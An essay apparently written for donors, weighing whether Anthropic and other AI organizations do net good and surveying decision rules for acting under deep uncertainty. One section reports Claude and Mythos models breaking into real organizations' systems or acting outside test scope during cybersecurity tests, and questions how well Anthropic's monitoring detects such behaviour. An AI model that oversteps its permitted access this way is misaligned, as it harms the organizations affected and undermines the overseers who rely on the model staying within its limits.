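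The ranking depends partly on what the reviewers chose to reward. Mistral complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes developers that publish their models and let customers add their own controls. More importantly, the argument depends on the difference in the chance of a catastrophe, *R* − *a*, which the grades don't measure and nobody else has measured.

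Anthropic published reports estimating its own risk in February and August 2026, and outside reviewers have examined its estimates. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of another risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low".

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this second rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring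 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Models' limited capabilities keep risk low for careless developers as well as careful ones, and this protection weakens as models improve. A low risk in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's risk will be lower than its rivals' when the decisive system is built.

Anthropic's record also includes serious failures. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude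 review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported separate problems in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

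These failures are evidence for a higher *a*, but they don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals. OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, and Meta and Google have confirmed that their models entered other companies' systems during tests. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will also report more incidents than one that doesn't search.

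A lapse in Anthropic's biological safeguards is easier to judge. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that, according to the August report, these classifiers did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse, but a careful company should have noticed it much sooner.

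Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from the models it already sells. People have used Claude for fraud, for writing malware and, more recently, for stealing Mexican government data. Khlaaf may be right that Anthropic's standard is too low, but Anthropic still scored highest in the index's category for current harms.

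### What a place at the frontier buys

Anthropic says it needs frontier models for its safety research because some dangers appear only in very capable systems. The behaviour of Mythos 5 supports this, but the UK institute discovered that behaviour through access to a frontier model and did not need to build one. A careful developer can therefore contribute a lot by giving outsiders better access than its rivals do.

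Anthropic has recently given outside reviewers more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review, although it removed nothing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. About a month later, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, including METR, would work inside the company and publish independently, also subject to redactions. A race to the top should look like this, although OpenAI may already have been planning the change.

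Companies can also copy each other in loosening restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. If people regard Anthropic as the most careful developer, each restriction it loosens makes it easier for the others to defend doing the same. The influence term *i* would then be negative.

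The evidence on Anthropic's influence on the law is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had sent to a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

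Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put an existing proposal into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it as what the company is asking for.

The forum commenter predicted in 2023 that a careful developer would oppose any regulation that slowed it down much, because it needs investors and talented staff and would struggle to attract them if it said loudly that everyone should slow down. Another participant doubted this, because a law that binds every competitor doesn't necessarily hurt any one of them, and large companies in other industries have supported rules that slowed them down. Amodei has since written an essay calling for the industry to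 pace frontier AI development, which counts against the prediction. Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn those ideas into policy.

### The pause commitments and Anthropic's sincerity

Until February 2026, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy committed it to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance that its models were safe. The company then dropped its commitments to do this unilaterally. A developer that stops alone may fall behind without reducing the overall risk much. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives developers a reason to loosen their commitments further.

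The change follows from Anthropic's argument that if less careful rivals will build powerful AI anyway, stopping lets them take the lead. The same reasoning would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as the rivals were worse. The old commitments were useful to outsiders because they set a limit that did not depend on what rivals were doing.

Calvin included the change in a list of nine reasons to be unsure what kind of company Anthropic is. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and replied with a list of decisions from the past year that had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. The list included strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to the release of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US Department of War.

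Decisions like these are good evidence of sincerity, because a company that only pretended to care about safety would avoid them. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he believes other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. Amodei argued that his list far outweighs Calvin's. However, he judged the decisions on his list partly by how much Anthropic sacrificed, and a donor needs to know how much good they did for everyone else.

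Amodei dismissed four of Calvin's items as ordinary business: a team that designs chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. He is right that these are weak evidence about his sincerity, since anyone who believed in the strategy would do the same. But they are directly relevant to *e*, the risk that Anthropic adds through speed and competition.

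Other items concern honesty. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim, and it concluded in its own assessment that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements barring former employees from disparaging it. It has stopped using and enforcing them, but Carlsmith still counts them against the company.

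A sincere leader may also be unable to keep a promise if investors object. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay critical of Anthropic, argues that fundraising and competition influence its decisions more than its formal safeguards do. One safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, appoints some of the directors. A commenter on Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, which would mean that investors alone could not dismiss Amodei. But a large enough majority of the voting shareholders might be able to change the trust and then replace the board. OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out, so donors have reason to be cautious about such arrangements.

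### The November statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

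Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organizers' three main charges: that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei had already responded to similar criticism in his October reply to Calvin. He wrote that much of what critics object to follows from a strategy Anthropic has held for many years, and that he was proud of the company's record despite some mistakes.

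The statement's signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree about whether faster AI is good are unlikely to agree on why Anthropic is harmful, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about the company's net effect. The statement is mostly about the gap between what Anthropic says and what it does, and the power it might gain.

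Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, four months after their institute's index ranked Anthropic first for safety. The ranking and the signatures are consistent, because the most careful company in an industry can still be unsafe. The signatures also make it harder to accuse the index of favouring Anthropic, despite Jaan Tallinn's ties to both the institute and the company.

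### How much Anthropic speeds up everyone else

A 2025 forum essay called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Carlsmith agrees that some of them have played a meaningful role in speeding up AI, citing Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example. Amodei did that work at OpenAI before Anthropic existed, so it is evidence about the founders but isn't part of the company's effect.

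The commenter who wrote in 2023 guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor.

The basis for this figure is very weak, since the commenter offered it as a vague guess and cited no evidence of when OpenAI would otherwise have released the two products. The participant who had questioned the prediction about regulation also objected to the inference that earlier products mean earlier advanced AI. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, its research would have continued, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive. The main developers already had enough money to work at close to full speed. A later release would also have delayed attention from policymakers, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow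 AI down.

The commenter thought that three to five months might be too low, because earlier products attract money and talent sooner and AI then helps speed up its own development. The other participant answered that most of these things would have happened before advanced AI arrived anyway, so bringing them all forward by three months would not bring advanced AI forward by more than three months.

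Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether Anthropic does more harm than good. In the example at the start of this section, Anthropic's care lowered the risk by 2 percentage points. A speed-up of three to five months would cancel that only if each year of speed-up added about 5 to 8 points of risk. At one point a year, the speed-up would add less than half a point. But *e* also includes the pressure on rivals to cut corners, which an estimate in months leaves out.

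Outsiders have better evidence about Anthropic's own speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

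Five days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what current ones had done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had already changed the threshold once that year. This makes its claims harder to compare over time.

Anthropic could improve its models twice as fast without the whole industry doing so. The effect on other developers depends on whether they learn its methods or take more risks to keep up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redaction is a sensible precaution for a company worried about a race, but it also keeps donors from checking how fast the company is moving.

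The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Suppose they had gone to other developers instead and reduced the risk there from 20% to 18%. With Anthropic, there is a one in four chance of a 12% risk and a three in four chance of a 20% risk, which also averages 18%. In that case, having a more careful developer does not reduce the overall risk, even before counting any speed-up.

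### Why Carlsmith joined despite his doubts

Carlsmith feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this thought experiment may mislead anyone who forgets what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. On balance, he expects Anthropic to be good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like.

He thinks a frontier company is unusually well placed to share alignment research, demonstrate frightening behaviour in its models, support regulation and put many AI systems to work on alignment at the right time. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do these things when they would seriously damage its business, as some of the most valuable ones would. A donor who shares this doubt should give the third premise a lower value.

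He also puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

Carlsmith did not treat whether Anthropic is good for the world as decisive, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organization. He writes that an employee by default strengthens whatever the organization is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful one needs a specific reason to expect their own work to have the opposite effect. His reason was the chance to influence the document that describes how Claude should behave. He acknowledged that this might not help much if the main danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents.

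He also took precautions against bias. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI, except about his work there, and he planned his finances so he could afford to leave. These steps don't remove the pressure from colleagues or the incentive of owning shares.

One commenter thought the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and objected that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the company, for example by working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith simply weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith did discuss campaigning for limits from outside, and argued that people inside a developer can promote them too. But he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with other work he could have done, which is the comparison most relevant to the first commenter's objection.

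Carlsmith did not think Anthropic should shut down alone in 2025. He thought a time might come when it should drop out of the race and devote itself to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wished he were more confident that it would. About three months after he arrived, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which made any such decision depend more on its leaders' judgement at the time.

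## How to decide when the arguments for help and harm cannot be weighed

A donor can study every argument about Anthropic and still be unable to weigh them against each other. The company's example may make its rivals more careful, but competition from it may also make them hurry. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either. The donor needs a probability to calculate an expected value, and the evidence may not support any particular one.

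### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two ways of being ignorant about the consequences of an action.

Greaves's example of simple cluelessness is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes whom they meet and which children they conceive, and those children affect many others. Over the centuries these effects will probably matter far more than the help itself, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If an action has 10,000 later effects, and each is equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the number of effects. But the helper has no more reason to think that helping will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will. The expected value of all these effects is therefore zero, and Greaves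 thinks we can ignore them when deciding what to do.

Someone faces complex cluelessness when they have specific reasons to expect an action to turn out much better than the alternative in the long run, other specific reasons to expect it to turn out much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of malaria nets. Saving children's lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign charity may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare.

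A donor to an AI organization faces both simple and complex cluelessness, but only the complex kind is a problem. The donor can ignore how a grant will change who sits together at lunch in a laboratory, but not the chance that the grant intensifies an AI race or spreads a good safety method. There are real reasons to expect each of these last two effects, and the reasons aren't symmetrical, so the donor can't assume that they are equally strong.

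*Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich 2025) explains the difference by how easily a small change in circumstances would break the link between cause and effect. A meeting at lunch leads to a particular discovery only if countless other coincidences also happen. But a developer that gains a strong competitor would probably speed up in a wide range of circumstances, so people can foresee this effect and argue about it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

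Greaves herself questions how serious the problem is. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children also face strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most use their judgement and aren't especially troubled. Perhaps donors should do the same, although they then need to know what using their judgement involves.

### A range of probabilities

An imprecise probability can represent this kind of ignorance. It is a range of probabilities, used when the evidence doesn't justify a single number. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) discusses an example by Daniel Ellsberg, in which an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red ball is one third, but the chance of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds.

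Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black explains both choices, because the first requires a probability below one third and the second requires one above it. These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know.

Now take the AI organization from the two-outcome model, which produces a benefit of 1 if its effect is good and a harm of 4 if its effect is bad. The break-even probability is 0.8. Suppose the donor's evidence shows only that *p*, the chance of a good effect, is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. The expected value of funding the organization is

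*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

This runs from −0.5 to +0.5, while the expected value of keeping the money is 0.

This is different from a tie. If the donor were sure that *p* was exactly 0.8, funding and not funding would be equally good, and an extra benefit of 0.01 would make funding better. With the range, the same extra benefit only moves the expected value to between −0.49 and +0.51, so the donor still can't tell whether funding is better.

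### Settling on one number

The donor could settle on a best guess and maximize expected value as usual. In *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, an online discussion, one participant argues that a forecaster who gives a range of 10% to 40% should either combine the analysis into one probability, say 30%, or explain which conditions would lead to each end of the range. Someone with no opinion about those conditions could then weigh the two ends equally and get 25%.

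The midpoint of the donor's range is 0.8, which gives an expected value of zero, so the donor may fund the organization or not. The donor should fund it at 0.81 but not at 0.79.

The main objection is false precision. The evidence doesn't favour 0.81 over 0.79, yet the decision depends on which of them the donor writes down. Taking the midpoint doesn't avoid this, because there is more than one way to find the middle. If the probability of a good effect is 0.7, the odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33, and if it is 0.9, they are 9 to 1. The average of these odds is 5.67, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85 and an expected value of +0.25. Averaging the odds of a bad effect instead gives a probability of a good effect of about 0.79 and an expected value of −0.06. More generally, as Greaves describes, treating possibilities as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides or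 measures them.

The best defence of using a single number for *p* is that the donor has to do something. Giving the money away means acting as though *p* were above 0.8, and keeping it, below 0.8, so donors may as well state a figure and let others criticize it. Greaves accepts that this view may turn out to be correct. A single number also makes a donor's decisions consistent from one grant to the next, which is hard to achieve with ranges.

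### Choosing by the worst case

A cautious donor could compare the lowest expected value of each option. This is −0.5 for funding the organization and 0 for keeping the money, so the donor would keep the money. The lowest expected value is different from the worst possible outcome, which is −4 for the organization.

The donor would do the same if *p* were between 0.79 and 0.99, which gives expected values from −0.05 to +0.95. A small chance of being slightly wrong then outweighs a large potential gain. Mogensen thinks it may be rational to be this pessimistic, but that a rational person surely doesn't have to be. He also notes that people who follow this rule will sometimes have to pay to avoid free information.

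AI donors who choose by the worst case could fund very little. Critch and Krueger found that they would have had almost nothing to write about if they had left out every research direction with potential for bad side effects. Not all of those directions have a negative expected value at the low end of a reasonable range, but many probably do, and these donors would reject those.

### Maximality

Under maximality, a donor may choose any option unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Funding the organization is better than keeping the money if *p* is above 0.8 and worse if *p* is below 0.8. Neither option is better across the whole range, so the donor may choose either.

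Mogensen finds this rule plausible because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support, but it permits many choices. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on an experience for a seriously ill child. Saving a life has many long-run effects that could be good or bad, including small effects on the risk of human extinction. If the donor's range of probabilities is wide enough, the malaria charity has the lower expected value on at least one of them. A donor who wants only to do the most good may then choose either charity. Mogensen doesn't insist that the rule is right, and he is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations are correct, but he says he doesn't know how to defend them without understating how uncertain we are.

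A second problem is that false precision returns at the ends of the range. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a forum post, argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a verdict can depend on where someone happened to draw it. For example, the donor may keep the money if the range starts at 0.79 but has to fund the organization if it starts at 0.81.

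The rule does exclude some choices. If a third option would do 0.02 of good at every probability in the range, the donor may no longer keep the money, but may still choose either that option or the AI organization.

Greaves considers a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if no other option beats it on any probability in the range. Under that rule, neither funding nor keeping the money would be permissible in the example. She prefers to say that there is no definite fact about whether either is permissible. This may explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't help the donor decide.

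Maximality permits more choices in AI funding when the reasonable range of probabilities is wider. Greaves and William MacAskill, another philosopher, have doubted that any reasonable range includes a probability on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, such efforts have positive expected value throughout the range. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) quote this claim in *Bracketing Cluelessness* and consider it overconfident. Informed people disagreed about whether RLHF and OpenAI had each increased the danger, which supports Kollin and colleagues' view, at least for particular projects.

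### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose setting aside the effects people can't weigh and deciding based on the rest, which they call bracketing. They intend it as a theory of what people ought to do, not just a way to save time.

In their version of Mogensen's example, a donation to the malaria charity benefits one child by 10, and a donation to Make-A-Wish benefits another by 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30% with the Make-A-Wish donation, but anywhere from 30% to 80% with the malaria donation. The expected value is therefore 6 for the Make-A-Wish donation and anywhere from −60 to +15 for the malaria donation. Under maximality, the donor may choose either. Under bracketing, the donor sets future generations aside, compares 10 with 1, and gives to the malaria charity.

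The simplest version of the theory drops each person for whom the better option is unclear, which can lead it to recommend an option that does much less good in total. Suppose one grant gives 1 to Ann for certain and 10 to either Bob or Carol, while another gives 20 to either Bob or Carol. If the donor has no idea whether Bob or Carol would benefit from each grant, this version drops them both and recommends the first grant because it benefits Ann. But the second grant is worth 20 in total and the first only 11, whoever benefits. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to find the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better in total. If the better option differs between those groups, the theory gives no ranking.

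In the running example, the donor has only one effect to consider and can't tell whether it is good or bad, so bracketing leaves nothing to count and gives no verdict. Now suppose the organization also gives hospitals a free tool worth 0.02 to their patients. A donor who treats everyone in the future as one group sets that group aside, counts the 0.02 and funds the organization.

The result changes if the donor divides the future differently. Suppose the benefit of 1 would go to people living this century, through better medicine, and the harm of 4 would fall on later generations. People living this century then have an expected gain of between 0.7 and 0.9, and later generations have an expected loss of between 0.4 and 1.2. The sign is clear for each group and unclear only when the donor adds them together. The two largest clear groups are now the patients with the people of this century,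 who gain overall, and the patients with the later generations, who lose overall. Because these results conflict, the donor no longer has a verdict, although the effects haven't changed.

A donor therefore needs a reason to divide the effects one way rather than another. Kollin and colleagues suggest that dividing them by region of space and time may work better than dividing them by person, because our actions change who will exist. They also admit that bracketing can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They offer a rule for series of choices that stops anyone from exploiting this, but aren't confident it is the best one.

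Most people are more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years, so Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to favour near-term causes. A donor who accepted bracketing would probably judge an AI organization by its effects over the next few years, or support malaria nets instead.

### Avoiding harm of one's own making

Many donors would be more upset to have caused a disaster than to have failed to prevent one. They are averse to risk in the difference they personally make. Suppose a donor gives double weight to any harm from a grant. The expected value of the grant is then *p* − 8(1 − *p*), which runs from −1.7 to +0.1 over the donor's range. The break-even probability rises from 0.8 to about 0.89, so the donor would decline the grant at almost every probability in the range.

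*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference can conflict with wanting the world to be better. In a talk on the paper, Greaves said that thinking about the difference one makes is usually harmless and even useful, because it directs attention to what one can control. Problems arise when people combine it with aversion to risk.

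For example, suppose that the world will be worth either 10 or 0, with equal chances. A grant would turn the 10 into a 1 and the 0 into an 11. This is an improvement, because it replaces an even chance of 0 or 10 with an even chance of 1 or 11. But the grant makes a difference of either −9 or +11, so a donor who counts harm double values the grant at 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 18 = −3.5 and refuses. Greaves and colleagues call this a violation of stochastic dominance, because the donor rejects an option that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

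These preferences can also lead to collective defeat, in which each person acts on them and the overall result is worse. Suppose 100 donors can each fund a separate project with a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. A donor who counts harm double values the project at 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and declines. If all 100 donors decline, the world loses an expected 20 units of net good.

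A donor who wants to avoid causing harm can reach the opposite decision from one who wants to avoid bad outcomes for the world. Suppose two views fit the evidence. On the first, other developers are careful, and the world will be worth 10 without the grant and 9.5 with it. On the second, they are careless, and the world will be worth −10 without the grant and −9.5 with it. The donor who wants to avoid causing harm refuses to make the grant because it might make the world worse by 0.5, while the donor who wants to avoid bad outcomes makes the grant because it raises the worst possible value from −10 to −9.5.

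*Better difference-making views*, a forum post, suggests ways to repair these views, such as comparing each option with all the others instead of only with doing nothing. But most of the repaired versions could favour risky bets even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, so they would give little support to a donor who wanted a reason to be cautious.

A donor may still have a moral reason not to cause harm. Many people think that a doctor who kills a patient has done something worse than a doctor who fails to save one. But this moral reason isn't evidence that refusing the grant will make the world better.

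### Why attempts to shape the far future may backfire

Greaves has suggested responding to complex cluelessness by choosing projects designed to improve the far future, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. If long-run effects matter most, it seems sensible to aim at them directly.

Friederich thinks this may make the problem worse. Anyone who wants to influence the far future must rely on causes that work dependably in many circumstances, and such causes usually have other dependable effects too. Research on reflecting sunlight away from the earth could help limit climate change. But if governments see it as a solution, they may do less to cut emissions, and the research could increase warming. A small nuclear arsenal may tempt an enemy to strike first. Research on dangerous pathogens may help prevent pandemics, or it may cause one through a laboratory accident. Even warning people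 about a neglected danger can give bad actors ideas.

One of Friederich's examples describes Anthropic's strategy without naming the company. A group that tries to make AI safer by staying at the frontier of AI development and outcompeting less careful developers could cause advanced AI to arrive before anyone knows how to avoid a catastrophe.

The side effects of malaria nets are easier to check than those of a method for surviving superintelligence, which has no past record to study. GiveWell has looked into whether nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, lead to unequal treatment in the communities that receive them, or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these is likely to outweigh the benefits.

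Forecasting research gives donors another reason for doubt. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) cites Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of political and economic experts, whose accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. Kruus adds that we don't know whether the far future will contain more happiness than suffering, so even a project that prevents extinction might do more harm than good. Kruus calculates that if we were completely ignorant about this, reducing the risk of extinction would be less cost-effective than some global health charities.

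These arguments are better reasons to widen the donor's range than to lower it. A donor who had never considered that a project might backfire should reduce *p*. But a donor who already allowed for this and now realizes how little anyone can predict might move from 0.7–0.9 to 0.5–0.95. The expected value then ranges from −1.5 to +0.75. A donor who decides by the worst case has a stronger reason to decline, and under maximality the donor may still either give or decline.

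### What investigation can change

One reply is that donors should try to become less clueless. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) treats cluelessness as a kind of fragility, where a belief is fragile if its holder expects to change it after thinking for longer. On this view, a donor who feels unable to weigh two arguments has found a question worth studying, especially if the answer matters more than the details donors usually check.

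In the example, narrowing the range doesn't always settle the decision. If an investigation narrows it to between 0.78 and 0.82, the donor knows much more but still can't tell whether funding is better than keeping the money. If it narrows the range to between 0.82 and 0.88, the expected value of funding is between +0.1 and +0.4, and funding is better whether the donor uses a single best guess, the worst-case rule or maximality.

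The donor can also make progress by estimating the size of the possible harm, even without learning anything more about *p*. If the harm turns out to be 2 instead of 4, the break-even probability falls to 0.67, and the whole range for *p* lies above it. If the harm is 10, the break-even probability is 0.91, and the whole range lies below it. An estimate of how much damage an organization could do may therefore be more useful than another argument about how likely the damage is.

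Friederich warns that in cases of complex cluelessness, more evidence can reverse a judgement. This is a reason to investigate before making a large grant that can't be undone, and not to trust the first answer, because a donor who stops investigating with an estimate of 0.85 might have reached 0.75 after another month.

### When to choose a robust option

A robust option has positive expected value on every probability in the donor's range. Suppose the donor could also give to a safe charity that would do 0.05 of good in the near term. The different rules then agree much more than before:

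| Rule | AI organization or nothing | AI organization, nothing or the safe charity |
|---|---|---|
| Single best guess of 0.8 | either | safe charity |
| Worst case | nothing | safe charity |
| Maximality | either | AI organization or safe charity |
| Bracketing, with the future as one group | no verdict | safe charity |
| Counting harm double, with a best guess of 0.8 | nothing | safe charity |

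Every rule in the table at least permits choosing the safe charity, so a donor who doesn't know which rule is right has a good reason to choose it. That reason is weaker if the donor has evidence that favours the upper part of the range. At 0.9 the AI organization is worth ten times as much as the safe charity, and a donor who always takes the safe option will miss such opportunities.

The donor also has to apply the same test to the safe charity. If its long-run effects could be worth anything from −0.1 to +0.2, it isn't robust. It only looked robust because the donor had examined it less closely. Friederich found it surprisingly hard to think of any way to reduce existential risk that nobody could have reason to regret.

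### When splitting a gift helps

Greaves observes that many donors who feel clueless hedge by giving less. This limits the damage if the organization is harmful, but doesn't make the gift more likely to do good. Halving the gift in the example gives an expected value between −0.25 and +0.25 and leaves the break-even probability at 0.8.

A donor can also hedge by splitting the money between organizations that disagree, but this is pointless if each one undoes the other's work. Suppose one group campaigns for an AI bill and another campaigns against it, and a full gift to the first is worth 5*p* − 4 while a full gift to the second is worth 4 − 5*p*. Half a gift to each is worth 0 whatever *p* is. This avoids doing harm, but so would keeping the money, and giving it to the safe charity would do 0.05 of good.

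Splitting a gift between the two organizations helps if each also does some good that the other doesn't undo. Suppose that a full gift to either organization also pays for technical training for officials, worth 0.1. Giving everything to one organization then has an expected value between −0.4 and +0.6, but giving half to each is worth +0.1 for every probability in the range. This is better than keeping the money or giving it to the safe charity.

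Mogensen discusses a similar pair of bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other reverses these outcomes. Under maximality, someone very unsure about the claim may decline each bet, yet anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. A donor should therefore consider such grants together, because judging them one at a time could lead the donor to reject both.

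An even split is right only if the two groups are equally effective per dollar. If a dollar moves the debate half as far when the bill's opponents spend it, the expected value of an even split could be anywhere from −0.025 to +0.225. The donor would have to give the opponents two thirds of the money to guarantee an expected value of +0.1.

Splitting a donation is most useful when the organizations do good in different circumstances without hindering each other. Research on controlling unreliable AI systems is most valuable if the race between developers continues, while methods for verifying a treaty are most valuable if governments agree to slow down. If the full donation would do 1 unit of good at either organization in its own circumstances and nothing otherwise, a donor who splits it evenly does half a unit of good in both cases.

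A donor who cares about the outcome should also consider what other donors are funding. Suppose they have given $90 million to control research and $10 million to treaty verification. Someone with $1 million would do more to balance total funding by giving it all to verification than by splitting it evenly, which would mainly balance the donor's own giving.

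## What evidence could settle the sign of an organization's effect

A donor who can't tell whether an organization will do good or harm can pay to find out more before deciding. The value of information is how much the donor expects it to improve the decision.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an organization is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, so funding it without further evidence has an expected value of 0. The donor can first run a test that is right 80% of the time, and fund the organization only if the result is good. Half the time the result is bad and the donor keeps the money. When the result is good, the organization has an 80% chance of being good, so funding it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. This happens half the time, so the donor should be willing to pay up to 3 for the test. A perfect test would be worth 5, and a test that is right 60% of the time would be worth 1.

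A test can also end a disagreement, such as the one between the two donors who gave an organization an 85% and a 75% chance of doing good. When the harm would be four times the benefit, the break-even probability is 80%, so the first donor should fund it and the second should not. A good result on the same 80% test would raise their estimates to 96% and 92%, and a bad result would lower them to 59% and 43%. Either way, they would agree on whether to fund it.

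The test has to be about the sign, though. If the effect could be 5 or 15 in either direction, and both directions are equally likely, learning that its size is 15 leaves the expected value at 0. Information about size becomes useful once the donor thinks one sign is more likely. If the effect has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad, its expected value is 1 if its size is 5 and 3 if its size is 15, so a donor who could do 2 of good elsewhere should fund the organization only if its effect is large.

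### Why good tests are scarce

Evaluators of malaria charities can count deaths every year and compare districts that received nets with districts that did not. The outcome that matters most to donors worried about AI will happen only once, after they have spent most of their money, and they will have nothing to compare it with. Even if advanced AI goes well, they won't know whether a particular laboratory helped or the world was lucky despite it.

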